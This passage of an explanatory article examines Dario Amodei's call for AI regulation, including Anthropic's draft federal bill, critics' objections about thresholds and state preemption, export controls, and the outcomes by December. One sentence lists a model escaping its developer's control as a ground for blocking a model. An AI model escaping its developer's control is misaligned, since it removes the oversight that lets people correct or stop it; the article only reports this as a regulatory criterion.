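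| Using a new model to improve its successors | Some provisions on automated research | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| State laws | Overrides several on frontier models | States may set stricter rules |

The October draft is weak, but it would not obviously hold back smaller rivals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that a model could be blocked only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could stop a model. Hashim adds that the judge would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits.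 Rules like these would protect every large developer from the government, including Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic had a reason to want that kind of protection, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its models in June. Bullock wrote in November that the bill was the only federal one the company had actively promoted. He had earlier called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

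The November principles look less like a bid for favourable rules. A company that wants protection from regulators usually asks for one federal law in place of many state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei asked for neither, so states could go further than the federal law, and companies that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. The waiting period would most set back the developer with the best model, because that developer gains most from using its model to build the next one. In the autumn of 2026, that developer could well have been Anthropic.

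Other parts would help Anthropic. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using American data centres remotely, and take stronger measures against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). According to HotAir, Chinese models that anyone can download cost up to 30 times less to use than American ones, so weakening their makers would help American developers keep their prices up. Amodei's stated reason is that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. The proposal would have both effects, so it isn't evidence of which one he wanted.

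The number of companies the rules would cover also matters. Amodei wrote that the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A critic quoted by HotAir replied that the October draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York and about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. If the critic is right, the definition would cover many models that are far from the frontier, and their makers would have to pay for audits that Anthropic can easily afford. This is the best evidence for Sacks's version of the charge, and Anthropic could remove it by raising the threshold.

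The essay did not satisfy people who want stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collects their replies. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to judge reliably whether a model will be dangerous, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. Bullock agreed with many of the principles but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills. As a test, he suggested that somebody write the law Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

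By early December nobody had introduced such a bill. Amodei has promised that advocating for one will be among his top priorities. Until Anthropic supports a law that would restrict it, his essays are better evidence of his own views than of what his company will do.

### The verdict by early December

The call got more attention than most developer warnings. In September, about seven in ten Americans told pollsters they had followed the news about it. Its effect on belief is hard to detect, since general opinion about AI barely moved that month.

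OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety work a higher priority and moved people and time to it, though the break-ins explain much of that change. Voters still ranked AI well below the economy and democracy, and data centres were the AI issue that came up most in campaigns. Democratic leaders say they will treat AI regulation as urgent, but they won't control Congress until January.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic's delay of a training run, are the decisions that can be traced most directly to the call. The call probably also helped bring about the White House accord. The call has not yet produced a law, and the bill with the longest history in Congress predates it.

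Nobody can say yet whether any of this has reduced harm. The catastrophe Amodei described had not happened by early December, but he had not expected it so soon. Anthropic delayed training its next model to put protections in place, and now plans to start in January. The evaluators it has let in could check whether those protections are in place by then.
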